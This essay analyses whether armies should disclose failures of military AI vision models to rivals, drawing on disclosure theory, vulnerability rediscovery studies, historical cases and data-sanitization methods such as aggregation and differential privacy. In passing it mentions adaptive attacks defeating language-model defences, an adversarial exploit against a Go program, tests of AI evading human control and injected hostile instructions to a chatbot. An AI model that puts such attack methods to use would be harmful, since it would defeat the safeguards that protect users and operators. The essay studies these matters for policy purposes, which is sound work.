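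Their main objections to sharing evaluations are that it could help make models more capable. Evaluators often try to draw out a model's best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own model. For instance, telling a language model to "think step by step" helps testers measure its limits but also makes it more useful. A numerical test of a dangerous ability also gives developers a score to aim for. Neither objection applies to the tree-line finding, which would help a rival's tank crews without improving any model.

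Other objections to joint testing relate more closely to exposing weaknesses. These tests may require privileged access to the models and the test equipment, and a partner could compromise either. Bucknall and colleagues don't mention searching for failures here, but a partner that can query a model repeatedly has the access needed to do so. Testing for cyber-attack skills may also require sensitive knowledge of cyber-attacks, which is separate from knowledge of the model's faults.

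They mention vulnerabilities most directly when discussing the two subjects they consider easier. Inspectors in a data centre could learn about weaknesses in its hardware, and shared standards for protecting model weights must not reveal flaws in existing security. Their ranking is therefore a poor guide to exchanges about military tests, where the main danger is exposing one's own weaknesses. It still supports sharing general procedures, because protocols that set out what both sides already know need not disclose anything private.

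*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) similarly divides the information that the British and American AI safety institutes might share with foreign partners. It considers evaluation standards and software safe to share by default. It puts detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area", mainly because they could help someone draw out a model's dangerous abilities. It recommends more protection for detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies because they could expose vulnerabilities. Those institutes mostly belong to friendly governments, so an army dealing with a rival would have reason to be stricter.

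Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that unofficial American and Chinese delegates could discuss without spreading knowledge of how to build powerful AI or accidentally revealing how capable a country's AI is. As an example of the second danger, they noted that if a country reveals that the AI in its critical infrastructure is not robust, rivals know what to target.

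Most of their other warnings concern capability. They considered it safer to discuss tests of whether an AI can evade human control than tests of whether it can help make weapons, because a rival would find the ability to evade control harder to use against another country. They also noted that a government might prefer its rivals to be bad at measuring their own offensive abilities, since the rivals would then find it harder to plan to use those abilities. If they are right, the case for helping rivals test their AI is weaker, at least for weapons that work as intended.

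The topics Guest and Williams consider safer to discuss include lessons about using red teams, rules for giving auditors enough access, and methods for detecting when an AI meets unfamiliar inputs. The detection methods would be useful for military systems, because software that recognises an unfamiliar scene can warn a soldier or hand over control. Guest and Williams warn that even these discussions become riskier when a technique depends on details of the system it protects. An army could explain how to build such a monitor, but should be more careful about disclosing when its own monitor fails to respond.

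They also observed that delegates may draw conclusions from the existence of a test. If a developer starts red-teaming for a dangerous ability, others may infer, rightly or wrongly, that its AI could have that ability. Some test methods also apply only to one type of model or level of performance, so describing them suggests which type the speaker has or how well it performs. The same reasoning applies to weaknesses. If an army's delegates ask a rival how it tests cameras in snow, the rival may suspect that the army's own cameras work poorly in snow.

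## How long a disclosed failure stays useful to an opponent

A disclosed failure stops being useful to an opponent once the weapon no longer fails that way. Until then, the disclosure harms the weapon's owner only if the opponent would not have found the failure alone. An army deciding whether to share a failure therefore has to judge whether the opponent would discover it anyway, and whether its own engineers can fix it first.

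Suppose an army discloses a finding today and repairs the weakness after $T$ years. Without the disclosure, the rival would have found the weakness at a constant rate of $\lambda$ a year, so its chance of still not knowing after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. On average, the disclosure gives the rival this much extra time to use the weakness:

$$\int_0^T e^{-\lambda t}\,dt = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

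| Rival's chance per year of finding it alone | Repair after 2 months | Repair after 1 year | Repair after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 2.0 months | 11.7 months | 33.0 months |
| 50% | 1.9 months | 8.7 months | 15.1 months |
| 90% | 1.7 months | 4.7 months | 5.2 months |

If the repair takes two months, the harm from disclosing a failure hardly depends on how good the rival is at finding weaknesses itself. If it takes three years, disclosure does the army about six times as much harm when the rival is poor at this as when it is very good. In practice, a rival doesn't find weaknesses at a constant rate, because it will search harder when it expects a war.

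### Swire's model of when disclosure helps security

In 2004 Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on computer security in the Clinton White House, published a model to explain when programmers are right that there is "no security through obscurity" and when the American wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships" is right instead. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises it, the answer depends on how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

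| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence | Information sharing |

Swire put armed forces in the lower left because they know who their own people are and can order them to install a fix, so they don't need to publish a flaw to get it repaired. The maker of a popular program can't tell all its users about a flaw without attackers learning of it too.

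Secrecy also protects a system better against a first attack than against later ones. Swire's earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives or watches will walk around it. According to Swire, secrecy protects less as attackers try more often, learn more from each attempt, and get better at sharing what they learn. A hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times with little effort, so hidden tricks in a firewall don't stay secret for long.

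If an air-defence missile is kept for a major war, a disclosed test failure could stay useful to a rival for years. The rival may have seen the missile only in parades and has had no chance to learn by attacking it. Swire used a major air-defence system as an example of a target where hidden defences may work very well, because an attacker can't rehearse the full attack in advance.

A drone that flies every day gives the rival many chances to test it, though the rival learns little from each one. In the earlier example of hidden tanks, the rival could see only whether a tank survived, and some hidden tanks will be hit even if concealment works. With the same invented numbers, the rival would need to hide about 34 tanks, on average, to go from even odds to 95% confidence that concealment works. That takes less than four days if ten tanks a day hide from the drone, but about eight months against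 a weapon that meets one tank a week. Both estimates assume that the rival already suspects the right condition. It could take far longer to think of an odd one, such as tree shade just after sunrise.

Modern armies also do well on Swire's last factor. He pointed out that in earlier wars a soldier who fell into a hidden pit had no radio to warn the others. A tank crew today has one, and headquarters can compare reports from the whole front.

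### Objections to the model

In a mailing-list argument about the article, Aitel (2004) objected in *Re: Security & Obscurity* that Swire used "attack" for two different activities. The first is looking for flaws in a copy of a program, which researchers control completely and can reset as often as they like. The second, breaking into someone else's machine, comes later, so the number of break-ins doesn't show how much the attackers have learned. Swire had replied that attackers sometimes lack continuing access, for instance when the software runs only on another party's system.

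A rival that has captured a working drone is in the position of Aitel's researcher, while one that has only seen it overhead is much closer to Swire's trespasser. An army that flies a drone daily over enemy territory will sooner or later lose one, and should then assume that its findings are ageing much faster than it would estimate from the number of encounters.

Adam Shostack, a security specialist, thought the amount attackers learn from each attempt was harder to estimate than Swire allowed. In *Swire on Disclosure*, he warned that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions because they expect attackers to need weeks. Swire agreed that it is often hard to estimate. The result in the tank example depends on this amount. The example assumed that the drone's army attacks 30% of the tanks the model recognises. If it attacked 60%, a tank's survival would be a clearer sign that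 the model had not recognised it, and the rival would need about 12 hidden tanks instead of 34.

In a message answered by Swire (2004) in *RE: Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Barry Fitzgerald argued that the military and open-source camps differ less than the model of when disclosure helps security implies. Open-source advocates demand disclosure only of software that people actually receive, and armies do not keep their secrets forever. Another reader, in a message forwarded by Farber (2004) in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that the model treats disclosure as all or nothing. An army can disclose a test failure in part, for example by saying that a drone struggles in low light without saying where or how often.

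The model also leaves out the benefit that Horowitz and Scharre had in mind, that a rival might read a finding and make its own drones less accident-prone. Swire's matrix counts only the help a disclosure gives to attackers and defenders of the tested system, and that rival is neither. The matrix will therefore put almost every exchange between rivals in the military corner, even one that makes war less likely.

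### How often a second party finds the same software flaw

Researchers have measured how often a second party independently finds the same weakness in ordinary software, which is called rediscovery. The American government needed the numbers to decide which flaws to report to software companies and which to keep for spying. Two studies from 2017 give quite different estimates.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart, is based on a collection of exploits that a private group built between 2002 and 2016. These were "zero-days", exploits for flaws that the software's makers did not know about. CyberScoop gives the chance that outsiders had found a flaw as 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years, but according to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter survived less than 18 months and another quarter a decade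 or more. Ablon and Bogart found no pattern that separated long-lived exploits from short-lived ones, and severe flaws did not disappear faster than minor ones.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) looked instead at flaws reported to software makers. Of more than 2,600 flaws, 12.7% had more than one independent reporter. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

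An earlier version of the paper put the rates for Chrome and Firefox about three points higher. Herr and colleagues corrected them after finding that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were automatic reports from Google's testing software or repeat reports by one person. The revised count required reports from two different parties, though one could be Google.

The studies' results differ partly because they counted different things. Many researchers look for flaws in Chrome and Android, some hoping for a reward, while RAND's group kept the flaws it had private. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of Black Hat conference slides, pointed out that RAND's figure also depends on the time interval, since a short interval gives a low rate.

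RAND's rate could easily be too low for an army's purposes. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* noted that RAND's dataset is small and perhaps unusual, and that it measures how often flaws become public. A foreign intelligence service that found one of these flaws would have kept quiet, so the flaw would have been counted as undiscovered. Herr and colleagues report that someone else had already found and used one of five serious flaws in a leaked collection of National Security Agency tools. They advise scepticism about the resulting 20%, because nobody outside the agency knows how many flaws it held in total.

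### Why the software rates may not carry over to learned models

Rediscovering a flaw would take longer with a military vision model than with ordinary software. A rival usually doesn't have the drone to test, whereas software researchers usually have the program. A software flaw also tends to work the same way each time, so a second researcher can recognise it after one success. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) point out that a problem in a machine-learning model has to meet a threshold of statistical validity. A rival who sees one mislabelled tank therefore needs more cases to tell a weakness from a chance error.

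Other differences suggest that an opponent would rediscover a failure faster. Attacks developed on a surrogate model may transfer to a model the attacker has never seen, and ordinary software has no close equivalent to this. Many failures of military vision models come from methods an experienced soldier would try anyway, such as using nets and branches.

The ring weakness in the Go program KataGo apparently went unexploited for about three years, until an automated search exposed it and other players began using it. An exploitation rate averaged over the whole period would have been too high before the search and much too low after it.

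Automated searching is also changing how quickly software flaws are found. An article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls the present a strategic turning point, partly because AI tools for finding vulnerabilities are appearing in both the United States and China. The 2017 figures date from when people did more of the searching, so they are best treated as minimums. An army that relied on the 5.7% annual rate to justify leaving a flaw unrepaired would be taking a large risk.

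### Chaff, a secret that both sides already had

By 1942 both Britain and Germany had tested strips of metal foil against their own radars and knew of a failure in their own air defences: strips dropped from an aircraft would fill a radar screen with false echoes. The strips, which the British called Window and the Germans called Düppel, reflect best when they are about half as long as the radar's wavelength.

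Britain and Germany both held back from dropping foil to confuse radar. Foil falls to the ground, where the enemy can pick it up and copy it, and each side feared that the other's bombers would then use it too. Britain used it first, over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, and lost 12 of about 790 bombers, far fewer than it had come to expect. German bombers were dropping their own foil over Britain later that year. Japan had also developed a version, which it used over the Solomon Islands in 1943.

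So each government was guarding a secret that its enemy already had. The delay still helped the British somewhat, because it gave them time to bring in radars that coped better with foil. After the attack, the Germans turned to night-fighter radars on a longer wavelength, which the original strips did not confuse, and by the following winter British losses were heavy again. Those strips were most useful for a few months, but radar remains vulnerable to foil, and military aircraft still carry it cut to other lengths.

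Chaff is only one case, and it is famous because three countries had the same idea. Tricks that the enemy never thought of are written about less. But chaff exploits a weakness that follows from how a whole class of sensor works, and an army should expect its rivals to find such weaknesses without help.

### Why repairing a learned model is not like patching code

In a learned model, the parameters that cause the error at the tree line also determine the model's behaviour everywhere else, so the error is harder to fix in isolation than a faulty line of code.

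*Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the drawbacks of defending a model against attack. Its main example is a competition to make image classifiers resist small, deliberate alterations. The winning entry was trained on over a billion additional images. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman also warn that a defence against one attack can make another easier. A model hardened against pictures altered to hide a tank may become easier to trick into seeing tanks that aren't there.

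Owners sometimes choose not to repair a model even when they can. Lohn and Hoffman recall that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but decided against retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million, because the bug wasn't critical. Models that adapt to each user are harder to repair, since a fix for one copy may not suit another and no one can easily check which copies remain vulnerable.

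Later evidence, mostly about language models, is no more encouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The defended Go programs likewise lost to new versions of the ring attack. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that companies differ widely in whether they acknowledge flaws specific to AI, and that in one case study even major providers were slow to respond to a report.

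Retraining can fix a failure that comes from a gap in the training data rather than from an opponent's calculation. After RAND's researchers retrained their radar detector on examples with reflectors, it recovered nearly all its accuracy. The tree-line failure may be of this kind. Suppose the army retrains the drone's model on several thousand pictures of tanks in early shade, and its error rate at the tree line falls from 39% to 5%. If the rate elsewhere rises from 3% to 4.5%, the model makes about as many mistakes over the 2,000 trial passes as it did before. The army would probably still accept the trade, because the remaining errors are much harder to exploit, but it would only discover the increase elsewhere by repeating the whole trial.

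Retesting takes time even for this one condition. To be 95% confident that the new error rate at the tree line is below 5%, testers need 59 passes without an error, which takes 12 mornings at five passes each sunrise. If the true rate were now 3%, as good as elsewhere, the model would still have an 83% chance of making at least one error in 59 passes, in which case the testers would need many more flights to show that the repair had worked.

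Until the weakness is fixed, the army can work around it, for instance by telling operators not to trust the label "truck" near trees at dawn. Lohn and Hoffman recommend more effort on measures like these, including additional sensors, and want failures disclosed to the people who use a system as well as to its maker. An army can tell its own operators about a failure without telling a rival.

### The Patriot's clock and Excalibur's six weeks

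Two cases from real wars show how repair and adaptation can race each other. Neither involves machine learning.

On 25 February 1991 an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, attributes the failure to a small software timing error that grew for as long as the system stayed on. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and its clock was off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked in the wrong place.

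Two weeks before the strike, according to GAO, the Army received Israeli data showing that the system lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running. The Army corrected the software, but the correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Restarting the system would also have reset the clock. The Army had warned units about very long running times but had not told them how many hours counted as very long.

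Nothing suggests that Iraq knew of the fault. If it had, Iraq could have exploited it without new equipment by threatening launches so often that crews were afraid to switch the system off, and then firing. The fault was ordinary and took days to correct, but it did its damage after the repair was made and before the repair was delivered. Disclosure would have helped Iraq use that interval.

The Russians appear to have adapted within weeks to Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional subcommittee in March 2024 that the shell hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, after the Russians had adjusted their jamming. In May 2024 the Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments that also put the success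 rate below 10%. Neither account came with published data, and shells can miss for reasons other than jamming, but the two accounts agree on roughly how far the success rate fell.

Russia didn't need a stolen test report for this. Satellite signals are widely known to be weak and easy to jam, and Ukraine fired the shells often enough for the Russians to see what worked. A leaked finding might have saved them a few of those six weeks. Disclosure can therefore do little extra harm when a weapon is in constant use against a capable enemy, though it would have done much more before the first shell was fired.

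### Repair first, then share

Software companies usually fix a flaw before announcing it, and armies could do the same. Swire thought that this often works because knowledge of new attacks spreads more slowly than people assume. Some evidence suggests that early disclosure does harm. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed to a limited audience. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and raised the risk of a first attack.

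Under this rule, an army would share the tree-line finding with a rival only after the new model is in service. The rival's testers could still learn that early shade confuses vision models and check their own, but its tank crews would gain little.

The rule works only if the army repairs every drone before it shares the finding. RAND found that makers issue minor updates every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems, and weapons are likely to be closer to the second figure. If the repair lowers the error rate at the tree line from 39% to 5%, and the army shares the finding when only 80% of its drones are updated, the average error rate there would be about 12%. It would be 5% if the army waited until all of them were updated. Allies that bought the drone may be further behind on updates, and an exporter can't always make them hurry.

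Even after a weakness is repaired, disclosing it can also help an opponent find similar ones, as the ring attack did in Go. A rival who reads that the army retrained its model for shade at sunrise may reasonably try shade at sunset, smoke or snow. Before the army shares a finding, a red team should therefore attack the repaired model with variations on the old failure. If they work, the army should withhold the finding.

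If the army waits to share a failure until it has retrained, retested and updated its fleet, the rival may meanwhile be fielding a drone with the same fault, and the accident that sharing was meant to prevent may happen first. This could favour sharing before the repair when a failure is hard for an opponent to exploit, as with the dirty lens, because the army then risks little.

An army that promises to disclose a failure "once the fix is complete" can put off disclosure for years by continuing to test. Swire argued that government agencies, which face no market test, have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society. A fixed disclosure date, with a right to object for named reasons, would be harder to abuse, though the delay doesn't help if the old model is still flying when it ends.

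If an army discloses failures only after repairing them, it will never disclose weaknesses that its engineers can't repair. These are often the most general ones, such as the tendency of image models to make errors when shown patterns calculated to cause them, and the rival's systems probably share them. The rival may therefore already know about them, and discussing them in general terms may do little harm. Disclosure is most harmful when the owner can't repair a weakness and the rival hasn't noticed it. Waiting doesn't help in that case, so the owner will almost certainly keep the finding to itself.

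## Whether removing or aggregating detail makes failure data safe to share

An army that can't repair a weakness, or that wants to warn a rival before the repair is finished, could share the finding without the details an attacker needs. Sanitized data is test data with identifying or exploitable details removed. Aggregated data gives only totals or averages over many trials, conditions or systems. Either kind is safe to share only if it would be of little use in attacking the system, and worth sharing only if the rival's safety engineers could still learn from it. The army can't share it with the engineers alone, because they work for the same government as the people who would plan an attack.

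The invented recognition model misses 2% of vehicles in a clear view, 5% in rain, 10% in smoke and 60% under partial concealment, or 6.15% overall. An opponent with the full table can always choose partial concealment and have 60% of its vehicles missed, while one who has no table and picks a condition at random can expect 19.25%. A sanitized version of the table is safer the closer it keeps the opponent to 19.25%.

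### Removing the system's name

Suppose an army has five recognition systems. One misses 60% of concealed vehicles and the others each miss 20%. The army tells a rival that "one of our systems" misses 60%, without naming it. The rival can't tell which system is overhead, so if it conceals its vehicles, the five systems will miss 28% of them on average. If the army had only one system, leaving out the name would give no protection.

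Other details can also identify the system. A report of thermal images taken at 300 metres over snow may fit only one drone in the army's inventory. The rival's safety engineers don't need the drone's name, but they need the type of camera, the altitude and some idea of the training data to judge whether their own drone might fail in the same way. The army therefore has to choose between a report that hides the system and one that engineers can apply to another system.

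Civil aviation has successfully removed names from safety reports for decades. NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* describes a voluntary scheme that has collected over 2 million reports of near misses and other hazards since 1976. Analysts remove identifying details, then put the reports in a public database. The Federal Aviation Administration protects reporting pilots from fines and licence action that some could otherwise face. An older NASA summary, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, records over 6,000 safety alerts and no case of the scheme exposing a reporter's identity.

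NASA's aviation reporting scheme hides who made a mistake and publishes the hazard. Airlines don't need the pilot's name to use the report, and few people would want to make another crew repeat the error. An opponent wants a weapon to repeat its errors, so an army would have to hide the kind of hazard information that NASA publishes.

With help from more than 15 companies, MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, launched a scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community, though a rival state would be unlikely to be admitted. Members receive anonymized data on attacks and accidents involving working AI systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2024), the MITRE unit behind the scheme, describes the data as "appropriately sanitized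 and technically focused". Anonymity protects the company that had the incident, while restricting membership keeps the technical details from attackers.

Sundar (2025) announced plans in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* to circulate anonymized failures faster and to produce vulnerability reports that others can reproduce. These aims are compatible when the recipients are trusted, but they would conflict for a weapon, because an opponent could also reproduce the failure. By May 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) had built scenarios that imitate attacks on AI systems, such as slipping hostile instructions into an organisation's chatbot, and planned to release the code publicly. The code would also help attackers, but it is generic and doesn't show which company's chatbot is weak.

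### Broad categories

The army could make the conditions less specific instead of removing the system's name. Suppose it merges smoke and partial concealment into "obscured view", which has a combined failure rate of 26.7%. An opponent would know to use one of the two, and choosing between them at random would give an average failure rate of 35%.

An experienced officer would do better. In the earlier example, an experienced officer with no record chose concealment 70% of the time and each other condition 10% of the time. With the same preference within the merged category, the officer would choose concealment seven times in eight, and the failure rate would be about 54%.

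| What the army releases | Opponent who picks at random | Experienced officer | Where the recipient would test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | 60% | 60% | Concealment |
| Smoke and concealment merged | 35% | 54% | Smoke and concealment |
| Overall rate only | 19.25% | 43.7% | No guidance |

The best argument for broad categories is that they hinder an opponent more than a recipient. If a report merges failures in smoke with failures under concealment, the recipient's engineers can test their own model in both conditions, which takes only one more set of trials than they would otherwise need. But the opponent has to commit its vehicles to one or the other before a battle, without knowing which the system handles worse.

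But the rival could undo the merging with its own tests. If its model learned from similar images, its engineers will probably find that concealment hurts the model's performance much more than smoke does, and they can tell the tank crews. If the two models are very different, both this inference and the original warning are weaker.

Broad categories can also make data much less useful to people studying safety, as happened with NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service. The project surveyed pilots about events such as bird strikes and promised them confidentiality. NASA refused a freedom-of-information request for the answers and released them only after the refusal drew publicity. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) examined the released data, from which NASA had removed the sensitive details.

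NASA replaced the date of each airline pilot's interview with the year, so analysts could not see seasonal patterns, such as more bird strikes in summer, or other changes within a year. In its first release, NASA also moved very rare events into separate tables and lowered unusually high counts, so the data understated how often some events happened. An army that removed its rarest conditions in the same way might well delete its worst findings, because a model has usually had the least training on rare conditions.

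For the second release, NASA published all 26,168 records, with a separate file for each type of event. It shuffled the files so that nobody could link one pilot's answers across them, which also stopped analysts from spotting pilots whose answers were implausible throughout. NASA also published a file of actual flying hours and numbers of flights, and the National Research Council pointed out that analysts could use it to calculate exact event rates for the published categories instead of estimates. This was helpful for aviation safety, but an army that published a similar file could accidentally reveal what its categories were meant to hide.

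The council concluded that NASA had apparently not fully considered how people would use the data when it decided what to remove. For example, NASA could have published more totals for particular groups of pilots without risking anyone's confidentiality. An army should similarly ask what decision a recipient faces before choosing the categories. Thurnherr suggested that less detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies might be shareable where detailed ones are not.

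### Overall rates

If the army publishes only the overall failure rate of 6.15%, the opponent doesn't learn which condition to choose, but the recipient also doesn't learn which conditions to test. The recipient could still use the rate to help interpret an incident.

Suppose an armed patrol drone fires on a rival's ship, and the rival believes that the drone's owner orders such an attack in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. If the drone fires by mistake in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, there is a 91% chance that the attack was an accident. If it does so in 1 of every 100,000, the chance is 9%. The rival can use the overall error rate to decide whether to retaliate without knowing what confuses the drone. But the owner might exaggerate the rate to excuse a deliberate attack, so the rival would need some reason to believe it.

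CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, published a total that is less useful to an attacker after a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), more than 200 participants, including clinicians, tested three popular language models on summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. They used fictional patients and recorded over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. A spokesperson mentioned demographic bias but gave few other details. CDAO also masked the models' names. Its stated reasons were to prevent bias and keep the data anonymous during the evaluation, and did not include hiding weaknesses from attackers.

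Without the number of attempts, a reader can't turn 800 findings into a failure rate. The participants may also have found the same few faults many times. The total is almost useless to an opponent, and it gives another country's military hospital little more than a reason to check for demographic bias. CDAO planned to build benchmark datasets from the exercise for judging future vendors. Those datasets would be more useful to both, because they would presumably include questions that had exposed faults.

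### Recovering the missing rate by subtraction

Two harmless totals can reveal a dangerous one. Suppose the army publishes the 6.15% overall rate, and the drone's manufacturer advertises a rate of 3.32% "excluding concealed vehicles". A reader who knows that concealment made up 5% of the trials can calculate the rate that neither of them published:

$$\frac{6.15 - 0.95 \times 3.32}{0.05} \approx 60$$

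Rounding both figures to whole percentages, 6% and 3%, gives limited protection. A reader can still work out that the rate under concealment lies between about 44% and 83%, which is enough for a tank crew to know that concealment often works. Rounding both to the nearest 5 points would hide that rate completely, but both figures would then be 5%. They would stay at 5% if the overall rate later fell to 3%, so a recipient couldn't tell whether the model had improved.

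Executive Order 13526 addresses this danger in its rule on compilations. Unclassified items may be classified as a group if together they reveal an association that meets the standard for classification and that the items don't reveal separately. The 60% rate is such an association. The rule works well when one office holds both figures and checks them before release, but badly when the army publishes one in March and the manufacturer publishes the other in October, because a rival can then combine them.

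### Reconstruction and added noise

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that totals can reveal individual records even when the totals are slightly wrong. They considered a database with $n$ entries, each a 0 or a 1, such as a list of trials marked as successes or failures. An attacker can't see the entries but can ask how many 1s there are in any selection of them, and the owner gives slightly wrong answers to protect the data. If the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, the attacker can reconstruct almost the whole list with a manageable number of questions.

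The attacker asks how many failures occurred in each of many random, overlapping selections of trials, then looks for a list of outcomes that fits all the answers. For $n$ trials, two lists that differ in many places will usually give counts that differ by around $\sqrt{n}$ for some of the selections, so small errors in the answers can't hide the difference. With 10,000 trials, $\sqrt{n}$ is 100, so the owner's answers would have to be off by something like 100 failures to protect against this attack.

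Although a rival normally can't query an army's database, each published total gives it the result of one possible query, and totals accumulate over the years. If a system is tested under only four conditions, a rival can work out all four failure rates from four suitable totals, provided it knows how many trials of each condition went into each total.

From published tables of the 2010 census, the US Census Bureau rebuilt individual records that exactly matched its confidential ones for 46% of the population. Critics replied that many of these matches would have occurred by chance. The dispute is a reason to compare any finding recovered from aggregated failure data with what a good guess would have achieved.

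For its 2020 census, the bureau adopted differential privacy, which Nissim helped to invent in 2006. It adds random noise according to a rule. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of a database that differ in one entry, and let $M$ be the noisy procedure that produces the published figure. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

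When $\varepsilon$ is small, the published figure would have been almost as likely if any one entry had been different, so a reader can learn very little about that entry.

Differential privacy hides the result of any single trial, but it doesn't hide a failure mode that appears across many trials. Suppose the recognition model's figures come from 2,000 trials, 100 of them with concealed vehicles. One trial can change the overall rate by at most 0.05 points. If the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ is 1, the standard method adds noise averaging about 0.05 points. An opponent who subtracted one noisy figure from the other could still usually estimate the 60% rate for concealed vehicles to within a couple of points.

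To hide the combined result of all 100 concealment trials, the army would need 100 times as much noise, or about 5 points on average. The published 6.15% might then come out as 1% or 11%, so the recipient couldn't rely on it. Differential privacy is meant to preserve general patterns, so that a health survey can show that smoking causes cancer without exposing any one patient. The army, however, wants to hide the general pattern. Differential privacy might still help conceal what happened on one flight or to one unit.

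### Delay, retired systems and artificial examples

An army can keep every detail in the record and delay its release until the weakness has been repaired. An opponent then learns little about the fielded system, and the recipient still gets the full lesson, though later. But even announcing a repair can help an attacker. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) noted that developers who publicise a security patch also give attackers a guide to any system that hasn't installed it.

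Even a long delay doesn't always make failure data safe to share. Under Executive Order 13526, agencies normally have to declassify historically valuable records after 25 years, but they may hold back records that would reveal current vulnerabilities in national security systems. The exemption makes sense for old weapons that are still in service and for weaknesses that the army never repaired.

Failure data can still help an opponent after the tested system is retired, though releasing it then seems safer than releasing it after a delay. The system's successor may have been trained on the same images, and an ally may still fly the original. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the successor kept the weakness, and that without the weakness it would miss 10% of concealed vehicles. The opponent should then expect the successor to miss 22.5% of them, compared with 60%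 for the old model. The recipient must also guess whether the finding applies to its own newer drones. If it does, the recipient gets a complete example, with the condition, the rate and the cause, as it would from a delayed release.

Artificial examples invented from scratch, such as the broken defences that the Pentagon's GARD programme published for practice, contain no facts about a real system. A recipient can learn from them how a failure arises and how to look for it, but not how often it happens in real weapons. The choice of examples might still reveal what worries the army, as could the questions it asks a rival about testing cameras in snow.

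An army could also have a computer generate fictional trials with the same statistics as the real ones. The recipient learns about the effect of concealment only if the fictional trials preserve the 60% failure rate under concealment, and in that case the opponent can learn it from them too.

GAO combined most of these techniques in its 2018 report, which reviewed cybersecurity tests conducted on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017. Because the vulnerabilities of particular weapons are classified, GAO did not name any weapon, programme office or test. It used a fictitious weapon in its diagrams and kept some examples vague. It also warned that a fault found during a weapon's development might no longer exist in the fielded version. The Pentagon cleared the report for release, and GAO planned to brief Congress on the classified details.

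The public report still contained a serious warning that testers had used relatively simple tools to take control of weapons and had mostly gone undetected, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Any country's weapons programme could use this to check its own passwords. An opponent would learn that simple attacks are worth trying, but it would probably have tried those first anyway. These faults were in ordinary software, though, and few lessons about learned models are both as general and as useful.

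### Why blurring affects every reader

A theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s explains why these techniques keep running into the same difficulty. If a clerk blurs a full test report by following a fixed rule, such as merging rows, rounding numbers or adding random noise, and uses no other information about the system, then anyone with the full report could do the same. A reader with the full report can therefore do at least as well, in any decision, as a reader with the blurred one.

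Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one report is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, the second is a blurred version of the first. Blurring a record cannot make it more useful to a safety engineer than the original. At best, it becomes much less useful to the opponent and hardly less useful to the engineer. How much each loses depends on the decisions they have to make.

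To keep its own drone from mistaking tanks for trucks at the tree line, the rival needs to know about tree shade and sunrise, but its tank crews could use the same details to fool the tested drone. Publishing only the cause doesn't help much. If the published cause is that the training set contained few early-morning images, the rival's engineers learn what to add, but its crews also learn roughly when to move.

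Failure data can be shared safely after removing or aggregating detail when the information needed for the intended use differs from the information needed for an attack. Suppose the army reports that its laboratory scores were too high because the test images came from the same flights as the training images. This report, like general advice on keeping training and test images separate, helps the rival's engineers but doesn't help its tank crews defeat the system. Similarly, the rival needs the patrol drone's overall error rate to interpret an incident, but an attacker needs to know the conditions in which the drone fails.

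Rivals have sometimes agreed in advance on how to share useful information without revealing sensitive detail. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Observers could see large military forces, which mattered for reassurance, but not every fine detail of the equipment.

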